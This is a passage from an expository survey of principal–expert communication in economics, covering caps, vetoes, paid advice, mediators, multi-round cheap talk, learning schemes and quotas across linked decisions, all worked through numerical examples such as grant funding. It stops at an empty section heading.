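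Randomness can therefore help here, although it did not help when the principal knew that all states were equally likely. How much it helps depends on the bias. With *b* = 0.1, it reduces the worst-case loss only from 0.010 under full delegation to 0.009999, which hardly justifies the more complicated rule. With *b* = 0.5, it reduces the loss from 0.25, under either full delegation or a fixed action of 0.5, to about 0.17.

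McGovern and colleagues also consider several similar decisions at once. If the principal doesn't know how the states are related, she gets the best guarantee by treating each decision separately. In the worst case all the states are equal, so she learns nothing by comparing the expert's reports across decisions. To set quotas, which link decisions, she needs some knowledge of how often each state occurs.

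### The temptation to overrule

All of these rules require the principal to keep a promise it will want to break. When an expert with a bias of 0.1 chooses 0.5, the principal can infer that the state is 0.4 and would like to lower the action to 0.4. If the expert expects this, her choice becomes cheap talk. The principal has no reason to change the action when she chooses the cap of 0.9, because it then knows only that the state is between 0.8 and 1, and it would choose 0.9 itself.

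*Veto-Based Delegation* (Mylovanov, 2004) shows that the principal can get the same result with a weaker promise. The expert proposes an action, which the principal can approve or veto but not amend. If the principal vetoes it, a default action that the principal chose in advance takes effect.

In this example the default should be 0.9. Suppose the expert proposes 0.5. The principal infers that the state is 0.4, so approval would put the outcome 0.1 from the principal's ideal and a veto would put it 0.5 away. The principal therefore approves, as it would for any proposal below 0.9. It can credibly veto anything higher, for example because it believes that an expert who makes such a proposal has seen a state of 0.9. The outcome is the same as under the best cap, but the principal only has to commit to the default and to not amending proposals.

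The British Parliament has a somewhat similar procedure, in which delegated legislation becomes law unless Parliament rejects it within 40 days. The default there is usually the existing law, and a default not chosen for the purpose can work badly. If the default were 0.5, a principal who took proposals at face value would veto any proposal between 0.5 and 0.7, because 0.5 would be closer to what it wanted. The expert would then have to disguise what she knew.

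Giving the principal more power to overrule the expert makes things worse. Mylovanov finds that, in a setting like this one, an efficient outcome is possible only if the principal, after rejecting a proposal, has at most one of the actions the rule is meant to produce still available, and that action must be the most extreme one. With more choice, the principal would correct the expert's bias too often, the expert would reveal less in response, and both would be worse off.

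The choice of default also helps explain a disagreement about vetoes. Dessein found that keeping a veto typically hurts the principal unless the conflict of interest is extreme. *Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication* (Marino, 2007) describes a model in which a veto beats delegation at any feasible level of conflict if it deters the expert from proposing bad projects and such projects are common enough. Mylovanov's result implies that a veto with the right default can be at least as good as any other arrangement.

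A principal that can't give up the final choice may still be able to limit its own options. Suppose an agency can commit to awarding only two sizes of grant, but chooses between them after hearing the expert. With *b* = 0.1, the best sizes are 0.26 and 0.74. The expert recommends the smaller one in states below 0.4. The agency would then prefer to give 0.2, but 0.26 is the closer of the two sizes, so it follows her advice. Its expected loss is 0.026, less than the 0.031 from unrestricted talk but three times the loss under the cap.

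Repeated dealings can take the place of a formal commitment, because a principal that overrules the expert today may get worse advice later.

### Paying for advice

Some principals can promise to pay for advice but not to follow it. Krishna and Morgan (2008), in *Contracting for information under imperfect commitment*, find that such a principal could get complete honesty by paying for it, but that doing so is never optimal.

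The sliding scale shows why honesty is so expensive. Suppose both parties value money in the same units as their losses, and the principal can't fine the expert. If the principal believes her, exaggerating the state by a small amount ε is worth about 2*b*ε to her. To cancel this gain, the payment must fall by 2*b* for each unit increase in the state she reports, from 2*b* at the bottom of the scale to zero at the top. The average payment is therefore *b*. With *b* = 0.1, the principal would pay 0.1 to avoid a loss of 0.083, so it would do better to ignore her.

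The best contract pays only for exact reports, and only in some states. Krishna and Morgan call it "bang-bang" because it removes the conflict of interest completely in one part of the scale and leaves it in place in the rest. For example, with *b* = 0.1 the principal can pay 0.05 for a report of 0, falling steadily to 0.01 for a report of 0.2, and nothing for the vaguer messages "between 0.2 and 0.4" and "above 0.4". The expert then reports honestly in every state. The payments average 0.006 and the loss from the remaining errors averages 0.019, for a total of 0.025.

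Paying the expert is better than free talk, but the decision-maker loses about a third as much with the cap, which involves no payments. In this example, being able to commit to a decision rule is worth more than being able to pay. Krishna and Morgan find that contracts help most when the conflict of interest is moderate.

### Publishing a study first

Sometimes the size of the expert's bias depends on facts that neither party knows yet. Jain and Roy (2026), in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*, consider a manufacturer whose regional manager knows the local conditions for a new product line. She wants more capacity than headquarters does, especially when demand looks strong. Headquarters can commission a public study of demand before asking for her advice. The study affects how far headquarters can trust her account of local conditions, even though it provides no information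 about them.

A study can lower the expected bias after some reports only by raising it after others, so the average stays the same. Suppose the expected bias is 0.1, and a study would reveal it to be either 0.05 or 0.15, with equal probability. Suppose also that demand affects only what the expert wants. The study then lowers the principal's expected loss slightly under cheap talk, from 0.031 to 0.030, but raises it under the best cap, from 0.0087 to 0.0102.

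The cap works well when the bias is small. The loss is then roughly *b*², so a larger bias raises the expected loss by more than an equally likely smaller one lowers it. The opposite is true when the bias is large, because the loss can never exceed 0.083. If the expected bias is 0.35 and the study would show it to be either 0.2 or 0.5, the expected loss under the cap falls from 0.065 to 0.056. Jain and Roy conclude that a principal who can commit to a cap should publish nothing when the bias is sure to be small. When the bias may be large, the most useful study identifies some of the cases where it is, so that the principal can take away the expert's discretion in those cases.

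Without commitment, the best study never leaves the expert with a bias at which a slight increase would reduce the number of ranges she can distinguish. In Jain and Roy's main example, a fully revealing study would let the manager distinguish five ranges after news of weak demand and none after news of strong demand. The best study is deliberately vague. It lets her distinguish four ranges after one of its reports and two after the other, and headquarters' loss is about 6 percent lower than with full disclosure. If headquarters could commit to a cap instead, it would do best to publish no study, and its loss would be 72 percent lower than with the best study and cheap talk.

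Vagueness is a drawback when headquarters knows only what the published report says about demand. A firm can avoid this problem by keeping the detailed data for its own use and publishing only broad categories, because the manager's willingness to be candid depends only on what she has been told.

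## Noise, go-betweens and several rounds of talk

A principal that can't commit to a cap has to rely on talk, which isn't limited to a single clear message. On the sliding scale with *b* = 0.1, the principal's expected loss with one message is 0.0308. An unreliable channel, a go-between or a second round of conversation can lower that loss slightly. The improvement can be much larger if the principal acts several times on the same unknown state, or if the expert is still learning about it.

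### Messages that go astray

Roger Myerson gave an early example of useful noise in 1991. One player knows which of two states is true and can send word only by a carrier pigeon that arrives half the time. She releases the pigeon in just one of the states. If it arrives, the other player knows the state. If it doesn't, he can't tell whether it got lost or was never released. Both players do better than they would with a reliable messenger, because the second player couldn't have believed a message sent that way.

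Blume and colleagues apply this idea to the sliding scale. In their main model an error replaces the expert's message with a random one, but the outcome is the same if messages get lost instead. Suppose one message in 126 gets lost, and the expert uses silence as her lowest report. She says nothing in states below 0.04, says "middling" in states from 0.04 to 0.32, and says "high" in states above that.

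The principal answers "middling" with 0.18 and "high" with 0.66, the midpoints of their ranges. Silence is ambiguous. There is an 84 percent chance that the state is below 0.04, where the average is 0.02, and a 16 percent chance that a message got lost, in which case the average is 0.52. The principal's best response is therefore

0.84 × 0.02 + 0.16 × 0.52 = 0.10.

This makes the expert more willing to admit that the state is very low. She is indifferent between two actions when the state is *b* below their midpoint. If no messages got lost, the principal would answer silence with 0.02. The midpoint between 0.02 and 0.18 is 0.10, so the expert would be indifferent at a state of 0 and would never stay silent. With the noise, the midpoint rises to 0.14, and she is indifferent at 0.04. This makes three ranges possible instead of the two that a reliable channel allows.

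The principal's expected loss falls to 0.0300. The finer ranges alone would have lowered it to 0.0280, but it rises by about 0.0004 because some messages don't arrive, and by another 0.0015 because the principal can't tell a lost message from a deliberate silence. One lost message in 126 is the best rate for this bias. If more than about 2.5 percent got lost, this three-range arrangement would be worse than reliable talk.

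Blume and colleagues show that nobody has to set the error rate precisely if some messages are more error-prone than others. The expert can use messages with roughly the right error rate for her higher reports and all the rest for her lowest one.

### A neutral go-between

A mediator can add the noise deliberately. In the model that Goltsman and colleagues study, the expert reports privately to a neutral third party, who then recommends an action that the principal can reject. To improve on plain talk, the mediator has to choose some recommendations partly at random. A mediator who only passed on or withheld messages would not help, because the expert could do the same herself.

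With the best mediator, the principal's expected loss is *b*(1 − *b*)/3 for any bias up to ½. The expert must be willing to report the truth, and the principal must be willing to follow the recommendation. On the sliding scale these two conditions imply that

loss = [*b*(1 − *b*) + *m*]/3,

where *m* is the expected squared distance between the action and what the expert wants when the state is 0. The best mediator reduces *m* to zero.

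With *b* = 0.1, plain talk already comes close to this. An expert who sees 0 wants 0.10 and gets 0.15, so *m* is 0.0025, and reducing *m* to zero lowers the principal's loss by only 0.0008. With *b* = 0.25, plain talk is useless. An expert who sees 0 then wants 0.25 and gets 0.5, and reducing *m* to zero lowers the loss by 0.021.

| Bias *b* | Loss from plain talk | Loss with the best mediator | Can a finite conversation do as well as the mediator? |
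|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0159 | 0.0158 | yes |
| 0.10 | 0.0308 | 0.0300 | yes |
| 0.20 | 0.0608 | 0.0533 | no |
| 0.25 | 0.0833 | 0.0625 | no |
| 0.30 | 0.0833 | 0.0700 | no |
| 0.40 | 0.0833 | 0.0800 | no |

An arbitrator, whose decision binds the principal, could instead apply the best cap, which gives a loss of 0.0087 when *b* = 0.1. So at this bias, a third party is valuable mainly because it can bind the principal.

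In the funding example, a mediator can't help at all, because an expert below the alignment threshold would still make whichever report gave the best chance of funding.

### A conversation with a lottery

In 2004 Krishna and Morgan found a way for the two parties to create the randomness themselves. With *b* = 0.1, the expert first says whether the state is below 0.2. If it is, the principal chooses 0.1 and the conversation ends. If it isn't, they run a lottery. With probability 4/9 the conversation ends there, and the principal chooses 0.6. Otherwise the expert says whether the state is below 0.4, and the principal chooses 0.3 if it is and 0.7 if it isn't.

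They can run the lottery without trusting each other. While the expert makes her first report, each party announces a whole number from 1 to 9 at the same moment. They add the numbers and divide by nine, and four of the nine possible remainders mean "stop". If either party picks at random, all the remainders are equally likely, so the other can't change the odds.

The risk of stopping keeps the expert honest. If she sees 0.2, she wants 0.3. Reporting a low state gets her 0.1, for a loss of 0.04. Reporting a high state might get her exactly 0.3, but with probability 4/9 it gets her 0.6, for a loss of 0.09. Her expected loss is again 0.04, so she is indifferent between the two reports. In any lower state, she prefers to tell the truth. The principal's expected loss is 0.0300, the same as with the best mediator. This method relies on the expert's dislike of risk, whereas noise can help even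 when the expert doesn't mind risk.

The parties must also be able to stop talking when the lottery result requires it, even though both would do better, on average, to carry on. If the expert expected them to carry on regardless, she would exaggerate when the state was just below 0.2.

Goltsman and colleagues prove that no conversation of limited length can match the best mediator when the bias *b* is between 1/8 and 1/2. To match it, the principal would have to choose exactly *b* in every state up to 2*b*. But an expert who sees a state just below 2*b* wants an action of almost 3*b*. If she always made the lowest of the higher claims, she could guarantee an action between 2*b* and ½ + *b*. When *b* exceeds 1/8, she prefers every action in that range to *b*, so she would exaggerate.

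Krishna and Morgan also describe a different kind of conversation that improves on plain talk at some larger biases, up to about 0.35. When Goltsman and colleagues wrote, no one knew of an informative conversation without a mediator for biases above that level. They also couldn't rule out that a conversation with no fixed length limit might do as well as a mediator.

### Acting more than once on the same facts

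So far the principal has acted only once, after all the talking. *Dynamic Strategic Information Transmission* (Golosov, Skreta and colleagues, 2013) lets the principal act after every message while the state stays the same. The principal sees its payoffs only at the end, because otherwise it could work out the state from them. To the expert, a series of different actions is much like a lottery over actions, so some of the same methods work here.

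In one of their examples, a piano teacher wants parents to spend more on lessons than a child's talent merits. Her bias is 0.256, which is too large for plain talk to help. In the first period the teacher calls the child "interesting" if talent is below 0.058 or above 0.982, and "average" otherwise. The parents of an interesting child spend 0.25, and in the second period they learn whether "interesting" meant awful or great. The parents of an average child spend 0.52 in both periods. A teacher who wants to pass off an average child as great must first accept low spending, which is enough to deter her. The parents' total expected loss is 0.144, compared with 0.167 if they learned nothing.

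The same idea can lead the expert to reveal everything. Suppose the bias is 0.05 and the expert cares only about the current period. If she sees 0.4, she first says that the state is 0.1, 0.4, 0.525 or 0.975. These average 0.5, so the principal chooses 0.5. In the second period she wants the principal to choose 0.45. Telling the truth leads him to choose 0.4, which is closer to 0.45 than any of the other three values, so she tells the truth.

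Golosov and colleagues divide the whole scale into groups of two or four states like this one. Every group averages 0.5, so this expert doesn't mind which group she names. Any gap of more than 2*b* between states stops her from exaggerating within a group. The states in each group are at least 0.125 apart, so the grouping works for any bias below 1/16.

Waiting for full revelation doesn't always benefit the principal. In the first period the principal learns nothing that changes its action, so it loses 0.083. With the best plain talk at this bias, it would lose about 0.016 per period. If all periods count equally, waiting is better only if there are at least six periods.

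An expert who cares about the future is harder to keep honest. When she sees 0.4, she could name the group that contains 0.45 and later claim that the state is 0.45, which would get her exactly what she wants. To prevent this, the early actions must differ between groups so that she would lose as much at the start by naming the wrong group as she would gain later. The principal wouldn't choose these actions for itself, so the expert promises to reveal the truth only if it follows her early recommendations. Otherwise she will babble from then on, which is a credible threat because babbling is always an equilibrium.

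The expert has to mix states that are far apart. If she only narrowed down a single range, at the final step, when she was supposed to reveal the exact state, she would have the same reason to exaggerate slightly as in a single conversation.

Golosov and colleagues prove that full revelation is possible when both parties are perfectly patient and have the squared losses used on the sliding scale, but only for small biases, some time horizons and some distributions of the state. If the parties can change actions at any moment instead of at fixed intervals, full revelation is possible for nearly all distributions, provided the expert is impatient, the principal is sufficiently patient and the horizon is long enough. As the principal becomes more patient, its average loss then approaches zero.

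It is hard to imagine people talking this way. An expert would have to name a few widely separated possibilities, chosen with great precision, and the principal would have to understand why she chose them. The groups also depend on the exact distribution of the state. Even in the simple example, making high states slightly more likely would give the groups different averages. The expert would then prefer some groups to others, and the parties would have to work out new ones. The result shows that full disclosure in finite time is possible despite a conflict of interest, but I doubt a grant agency could copy the method.

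### An expert who is still learning

More practical methods are available when the expert doesn't yet know the state. In *Dynamic Information Revelation in Cheap Talk* (Ivanov 2015), the principal chooses a series of tests whose results only the expert sees. Each test shows whether the state is above a cutoff, and the cutoffs start near the top of the scale and fall in small steps. The expert reports after every test, and her first "yes" determines the action.

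An expert who gets a "yes" has no reason to hide it, because every action still available later is lower. If she gets a "no", she could lie and secure an action near the current cutoff. But she knows only that the state is below the cutoff, possibly far below. When the cutoff is *x*, the state averages *x*/2 and she wants *x*/2 + *b* on average, so lying would get her an action far above what she wants unless *x* is small. She prefers to wait when *x* is greater than 4*b*.

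With *b* = 0.1, the principal can therefore learn any state above 0.4 almost exactly. One last test, at 0.2, divides the states below 0.4 into two ranges that the expert is willing to report honestly. The principal's expected loss is about 0.0013, less than a sixth of the loss under the best cap, even though the principal makes no promise about how it will act.

Ivanov suggests using this method for weapons testing, where the military knows more than Congress and may want to spend more. If a weapon's value depends on the highest temperature at which it works, Congress could order field tests at falling temperatures and ask for a report after each. The order matters because by the time the military has precise information, it can no longer exaggerate. The method still works if the expert knows from the start whether the state is above or below some level.

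Ivanov (2016), in *Dynamic learning and strategic communication*, uses a more elaborate scheme to show that a principal who selects each experiment in turn can learn the state perfectly and achieve the first best. Golosov and colleagues describe a scheme of his that uses widely spaced groups like theirs. The expert learns from the first test only which group contains the state, and she learns the exact state only if she reports the group truthfully. But the principal must be able to change later tests in response to earlier reports, and the scheme can fail if the expert has even a little private knowledge.

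A principal may not need to control the tests. In Frug (2014), *Strategic Learning And Information Transmission*, the expert chooses what to investigate, and the principal can't see what she has done. In one example, a patient is equally likely to be healthy, mildly ill or severely ill, and would ideally spend 0, 1 or 2 on care, respectively. The doctor agrees about healthy patients but wants ill ones to spend 1 more than their ideal. If she already knew the diagnosis, she could credibly tell the patient only whether he was ill, because she would describe every mild illness as severe.

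Now suppose the doctor starts out knowing nothing and can run one test per day, for either the severe illness or the mild one. The patient will believe a report of severe illness only on the first day. The doctor's best plan is to test for severe illness first, report it at once if she finds it, and otherwise test for mild illness the next day and report the result honestly. Her expected loss under this plan is 2/3.

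She could instead test for mild illness first and, if she found it, call it severe. But if the result was negative, she wouldn't know whether the patient was severely ill or healthy. If she then reported severe illness, a healthy patient would spend 2 on care he doesn't need, and if she waited, a severely ill patient would spend at most 1. Her expected loss would be at least 4/3. The deadline makes her honest even though the illness isn't urgent, and she and the patient both do better than if she had known the diagnosis from the start.

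The possibility that the patient is healthy matters because a false alarm would then leave the doctor worse off. If she wanted extra spending in every state, she would be tempted to lie once she had ruled out everything except the mildest illness, and report the next one up. For evenly spaced, equally likely states and squared losses, Frug shows that the principal can still discover every state above a threshold that depends on the bias but not on the number of states.

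## Rationing recommendations across many decisions

In the funding example, advice, delegation and mediation all fail when the expert's alignment is below 0.61, because she wants every project funded. But a grant agency that judges many projects can fix how many times she says "fund", a rule economists call a quota. She can then no longer gain by praising every project, because recommending a weak one leaves her one fewer recommendation for a strong one.

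### Linking decisions

*Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2005) showed how widely this idea applies. In one of its examples, two people vote on a proposal, and each may care about it a little or a lot. When they disagree, the one who cares more should win, but in a single vote both would claim to care a lot. If there are two proposals, the rules can let each person claim a strong preference on only one. Each voter then has no reason to lie about which proposal matters more.

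Their general mechanism links *K* independent copies of the same decision. A preference that arises a quarter of the time must appear in a quarter of a participant's reports, and the mechanism then treats every report as true. A participant could still swap their reports on two of the decisions, but this can't help them if the rule for turning preferences into decisions is efficient. If it did help, a different rule would make them better off without hurting anyone else, so the original rule wouldn't be efficient. Participants therefore tell the truth as far as this quota lets them, and the share of reports on which it forces them to lie shrinks in proportion to 1/√*K*.

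Robert Townsend had used a special case in 1982, limiting how often a person with a risky income could claim that it was low. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) later loosened a bound that the original paper had stated too tightly, but the main theorem still holds. The theorem describes what happens as the number of decisions grows without limit. *Inefficiencies on Linking Decisions* (Hortala-Vallve, 2007) proved that linking any finite number of votes cannot achieve full efficiency.

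*Quota Mechanisms* (Ball and Kattwinkel, 2023) shows that, with enough decisions, a principal can use quotas to carry out exactly the decision rules it could carry out by paying for reports.

### Forty-five in every hundred

An expert with λ = 0.3 values funding a project at 0.80 after a "yes" signal and 0.51 after a "no", so she would like to fund both kinds. Suppose the agency tells her that exactly 45 of the next 100 projects will get money and lets her choose which. She satisfies her taste for funding equally whichever 45 she picks, so only the weight she puts on the principal's payoff affects her choice, and she picks projects with "yes" signals first. This works for any λ above zero.

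The quota is right on average, since 45 percent of signals are "yes", but the actual number varies. Its standard deviation is √(100 × 0.45 × 0.55), or about 5, and it misses 45 by about 4 on average. When there are too few "yes" signals, the expert has to fill the quota with projects that lose the principal 7/11, or 0.64, each. When there are too many, the principal misses out on projects worth 1/3 each. Averaged over all blocks, there are about two projects of each kind, so the loss per project is

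(2 × 0.64 + 2 × 0.33)/100 ≈ 0.019.

The principal gets about 0.131 of the first-best 0.15, even though the expert's unrestricted advice was worthless. The principal doesn't need to learn how the funded projects turned out.

For a block of *K* projects the loss is about 0.19/√*K*, so halving it takes four times as many projects.

| Projects in the block | Average miss | Loss per project | Principal's payoff per project |
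|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3 | 0.062 | 0.088 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 0.019 | 0.131 |
| 1,000 | 12.6 | 0.006 | 0.144 |
| 10,000 | 40 | 0.002 | 0.148 |

(A quota of 4.5 in 10 means four fundings plus a fifth with probability one half.)

Because funding a weak project hurts the principal more than missing a strong one, the principal should set the quota slightly below the expected number of strong projects. The principal gets 0.132 per project with a quota of 43 in 100, and 0.095 with a quota of 4 in 10. Even letting the expert choose one project out of two is worth 0.02 per project.

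If all 100 projects arrive together, the principal can ask the expert to name the best 45 and doesn't need to commit to anything. The projects she names are worth 0.29 each on average, and the others would lose about 0.60 each, so the principal wants to follow her advice. Chakraborty and Harbaugh's comparisons are credible for the same reason.

### Spending the quota early

Projects usually arrive one at a time, but this makes no difference if the parties are perfectly patient. The expert reports honestly until she has used up her quota of funded projects or has to fund every remaining project to meet it, and the number of mistakes is the same as before.

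An impatient expert would rather have her fundings early. If she turns down a weak project today, she can use the saved funding only after all the others, which could be many periods away. With λ = 0.3 and δ = 0.9, she therefore recommends the first 43 projects whatever the signals, and saves only the last two fundings for strong ones. The principal averages about −0.20 per period, the same as with no quota. With δ = 0.99, she still recommends the first 25 projects regardless of quality, and the principal roughly breaks even.

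Frankel (2016), in *Discounted quotas*, removes this temptation by discounting the quota too. His rule fixes the expected discounted number of times the expert takes each action. Funding a project today uses one unit of her allowance, funding one next period uses δ units, and so on. With δ = 0.9 and a funding rate of 45 percent, she starts with 4.5 units. She can still fund a weak project now, but she then has to give up funding more than one later. If she simply likes funding projects, she values the two options equally, so she again has only the principal's payoff to consider.

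In this example, the discounted quota leaves the principal with about 0.105 per period when δ = 0.9 and 0.136 when δ = 0.99. An ordinary quota over (1 + δ)/(1 − δ) projects would do about as well if the parties were perfectly patient. That is 19 projects when δ = 0.9 and 199 when δ = 0.99. Jackson and Sonnenschein make the general point that when decisions are spread over time, discounting in effect determines how many can be linked.

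Because a discounted allowance doesn't reset every hundred projects, the expert eventually either uses it up, after which nothing gets funded, or has so much left that everything does. With δ = 0.9 this can happen quite soon, which is one reason to consider entitlements that depend on the expert's past performance.

### When the principal doesn't know what the expert wants

The expert's exact alignment didn't matter in these calculations. Frankel (2011) makes this the main argument for quotas in *Aligned Delegation*. A school may know roughly how student performance is distributed without knowing how a teacher's preferences differ from its own. The teacher might be too generous or too harsh, or might fail too many students while also giving too many A's. Frankel looks for the rule that gives the principal the best guarantee, whatever the expert's preferences are.

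If both parties want higher actions in higher states, and the expert sees all the states before any action is taken, the best rule is a ranking. The principal fixes a list of actions in advance, and the expert decides only which case gets which. With *N* projects on the sliding scale, the lowest-ranked gets a budget of 1/(*N* + 1), the next gets 2/(*N* + 1), and so on. The principal's expected loss per project is

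1/(6(*N* + 1)).

With a bias of 0.1, ranking five projects already beats a single conversation about each one, with a loss of 0.028 compared with 0.031. Ranking 19 projects beats the best cap, with a loss of 0.0083 compared with 0.0087. The loss from ranking doesn't depend on the bias. A reviewer with a bias of 0.5, whose information is useless under the best cap, ranks projects as honestly as a less biased reviewer.

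A more flexible rule, such as one that lets the expert choose between a generous list of budgets and a stingy one, doesn't help the principal in the worst case. An expert with an extreme taste for large budgets would always choose the generous list and use what she knows only to decide which project gets which budget. The principal would learn nothing from her choice of list, so it would do at least as well by picking the best list itself. Under a ranking, every expert behaves as if she shared the principal's preferences, which Frankel calls aligned delegation. Bonuses don't improve the guarantee, because the principal doesn't know how much the expert cares about money. A teacher might be conscientious and ignore a bonus, or apathetic and think only about the bonus.

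A principal who knows that the bias is the same in every state, but not how large it is, can allow more freedom by fixing only the total budget. On the sliding scale, the expert then gives each project its merit plus or minus a common adjustment. With N projects the loss is 1/(12*N), as long as budgets can go slightly outside the usual range, so ten projects are enough to beat the cap. The equivalent for a teacher is a fixed class average. This would work badly with a teacher who liked to give everyone a B, but a strict curve would still work.

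Decisions made in sequence are harder. For example, a teacher may have to pass one of two papers and fail the other, grading the first before seeing the second. She and the school agree that better papers deserve to pass, but if the first is middling, they may disagree about whether it is better than the unread one. Frankel shows that a quota still gives the best guarantee if both parties have a form of squared-loss preferences, because they then compare uncertain cases by expected merit. The problem doesn't arise in the funding example because there are only two signals.

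Bergemann, Gan and Li (2026), in *Managing Persuasion Robustly*, reach a similar conclusion when the principal also doesn't know what information the expert can produce. In their example, a chief executive is cutting staff, and each division's manager designs the evaluations that guide the cuts. The manager cares about the firm's value but also about the division's size. The chief executive knows neither the manager's preferred size nor which evaluations are feasible. If the firm will dismiss 10 percent of the division whatever the evaluations show, the manager can't affect its size, so has every reason to choose the most useful evaluation available.

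Bergemann and colleagues judge a rule by its worst-case regret, the most the principal could lose compared with knowing the manager's preferences and options. They prove that some quota always minimises this regret. If the chief executive instead made the best decision after each evaluation, the worst-case regret would be as large as the entire value of full information. They assume that the manager, like the reviewer in the funding example, cares about the principal's payoff but also favours one of the actions.

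### Advice without feedback

When decisions come one at a time, a quota requires the principal to keep its word. Near the end of a block, the principal may have to fund a project it now believes is bad. Several papers study whether repeated dealings can make the parties keep to a quota without a formal commitment.

Jérôme Renault, Eilon Solan and Nicolas Vieille studied this problem in 2013, for an expert who reports a changing state and sees what the principal does. Jain (2026), in *Dynamic Cheap Talk Without Feedback*, builds on their method. The principal counts the reports, and when the expert has used one too often, the principal acts as if she had sent another. But no statistical test can catch an expert who invents a sequence of states that follows the same pattern as the real one and reports that instead. An arrangement can last only if she wouldn't gain from such a lie. In the funding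 example, the lie would swap some strong projects for an equal number of weak ones, which an expert with any positive alignment would dislike.

Margaria and Smolin later showed that when the parties are patient and the expert can respond to the principal's behaviour, the principal can be almost perfectly informed in nearly every period, even if a single conversation would be useless. Their result uses perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which requires each party's behaviour to be optimal after every possible history.

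But an expert may never learn whether anyone took her advice. For example, a doctor may not know whether the patient took the medicine. Kuvalekar, Lipnowski and Ramos (2022), in *Goodwill in communication*, study such an expert, and assume that the principal doesn't find out how good the advice was either. They find that an ongoing relationship often helps, but that it can give the expert as much as committing to a disclosure policy would only if a single conversation could too.

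They prove that the relationship is equivalent to a single conversation in which the expert can also "burn money", up to a limit. What she burns is her future influence. In the funding example, with λ = 0.3 and δ = 0.9, the principal could ignore the expert for six periods after every project she gets funded. This costs her 0.52, which is slightly more than a weak project is worth to her and much less than a strong one. She therefore recommends only strong projects while the principal is listening. But the principal gets only about 0.05 per period, because it pays for honest advice with long silences. Greater patience barely helps. With δ = 0.99, four periods of silence are enough, but the principal's payoff is still only about 0.05. (A principal that can see which projects fail could limit the silences to those.)

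Silence doesn't help at all when the expert's motives are state-independent. The think tank in Lipnowski and Ravid's example values reform 2 at 2 and reform 1 at 1, whichever is good. A penalty for naming reform 2 could make the two messages equally attractive, but only by lowering the think tank's payoff from naming it to 1, which is no more than it can get without a penalty.

Jain considers the same think tank and reaches the opposite conclusion. Over a block of 300 decisions, the lawmaker lets it name reform 2 exactly 200 times and reform 1 exactly 100 times. The think tank chooses its messages as it would in a single conversation, so the lawmaker is still barely sure enough to pass reform 2 when it is named. But he now passes it nearly every time instead of half the time. The think tank can't gain by changing which decisions get which message, because the totals are fixed. It averages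 5/3, its full commitment payoff, compared with 1 in a single conversation.

The two results differ because they use different definitions of equilibrium. Suppose the think tank has already named reform 2 200 times and names it again. The quota requires the lawmaker to pass reform 1, although he thinks reform 2 is probably the good one. The think tank won't find out what he does, so he loses nothing by breaking the rule. Kuvalekar and colleagues use perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which rules out a choice he expects to be worse. He therefore can't enforce the quota, so the think tank has no reason to respect it.

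Jain uses uniform equilibrium, which only requires that sufficiently patient parties can't gain more than a tiny amount on average by deviating. In a long block, the lawmaker rarely has to act against his own judgement, so he loses almost nothing on average by enforcing the quota. In the funding example, if the expert kept reporting honestly, a patient principal that ignored the quota would gain 0.019 per project in blocks of 100, but only 0.002 in blocks of 10,000.

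Which result is more relevant depends on whether the principal would really give up that gain. An agency with a written rule might well give it up. A person deciding alone would find it harder, because the losses come all at once. The average loss may be 0.019, but funding a project after a "no" signal loses 0.64.

The counts also determine who benefits. With Jain's numbers and the payoffs used earlier, the lawmaker gets 1/9, the same as in a single conversation. If he requires the think tank to name each reform half the time, it can name the good one. He then gets 1/3, and the think tank still gets 1.5. A lawmaker who can choose the counts should insist on equal ones.

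### Where quotas fail

A quota's value depends on how accurately the principal estimates the frequency of each signal. Suppose the principal sets a quota of 45 percent on the assumption that 40 percent of projects are good, but only 30 percent are. The expert would then get a "yes" signal 40 percent of the time, and honest advice would be worth 0.05 per project. The quota would add five weak projects in every hundred, which would reduce the payoff to about 0.01, even in a very long block. Overestimating the number of good projects does more harm than underestimating it. If half of the projects are good, the same quota still yields 0.225 of a possible 0.25.

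The agency can't easily fix this by being flexible. If it agrees to fund anywhere from 40 to 50 projects, the expert recommends 50. If it uses some projects to estimate the right quota, she exaggerates their quality to get a larger one. Ball and Kattwinkel prove that no rule for linking decisions gets almost all of them right across a range of base rates, unless the expert would have been honest anyway. They also show that no other linking rule gives a better guarantee against a wrong estimate of the base rate than a quota. With two possible signals, an estimate that is off by one percentage point leads to at most about one wrong decision in a hundred. If the agency could charge the expert between 0.51 and 0.80 for each recommendation, it would avoid the problem, because she would back only the strong projects, however many there were.

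When there are few decisions, chance alone can make the quota wrong. Ball and Kattwinkel show that with *K* decisions and two types of case, the expected share of wrong decisions is at most 1/(2√*K*). If a doctor has 100 patients, on average at most five get the wrong treatment.

Rationing needs many more decisions when the expert must make finer distinctions. A strict curve might require one A, one B, one C and one D in a class of four students who deserve B, C, D and D. The teacher could satisfy the curve with one wrong grade, by giving an A to one of the D students. But she would rather raise the B student to an A, the C student to a B and one D student to a C, which makes three grades wrong. Ball and Kattwinkel call this a "cascade of lies". Because of such cascades, their bound grows quickly with the number of types. Going from two types to three takes about eight times as many decisions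 for the same guarantee.

Quotas are also designed for an expert whose bias concerns how many projects get funded, rather than which ones. The NIH reviewers in Li's study favoured work close to their own. If a reviewer's bias towards funding applies only to her own field, and her alignment is below about 0.51, she will use a general quota on weak projects in her field before strong ones elsewhere. Separate quotas for each field would prevent this, but each would cover fewer projects. Splitting 100 projects evenly between two fields lowers the principal's payoff from 0.131 to about 0.123.

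Clustering has a similar effect, because the number of good projects in a block varies more when they come in runs. Suppose each signal repeats the previous one with probability one half and is otherwise drawn afresh, and a project's quality depends only on its own signal. A quota of 45 in 100 then misses by about 7 on average instead of 4, and the principal's payoff falls to about 0.117. The 100 projects are worth about as much as 33 independent ones. If a single event can make a whole block good or bad, as when a breakthrough improves every proposal in a field, a larger block doesn't help.

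Persistence lets the principal check the order of the messages as well as their totals. In one of Jain's examples, the principal requires every second message to repeat the one before it and gets a payoff of 7/3, compared with at most 2 in equilibria that rely on message totals alone. But Ball and Kattwinkel note that Yingni Guo and Johannes Hörner studied a good whose value to the agent persists over time and found that a simple discounted quota is no longer the best rule unless the parties are extremely patient.

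## Threatening to stop listening after wrong advice

A quota does not depend on how the funded projects turn out. In Jain's model nobody sees the results, so the principal can only count messages. A principal that does see them can instead follow the expert until her advice proves wrong and then stop listening. Results let the principal judge individual recommendations, but they are imperfect evidence of honesty when the expert can make mistakes.

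### When every lie comes out

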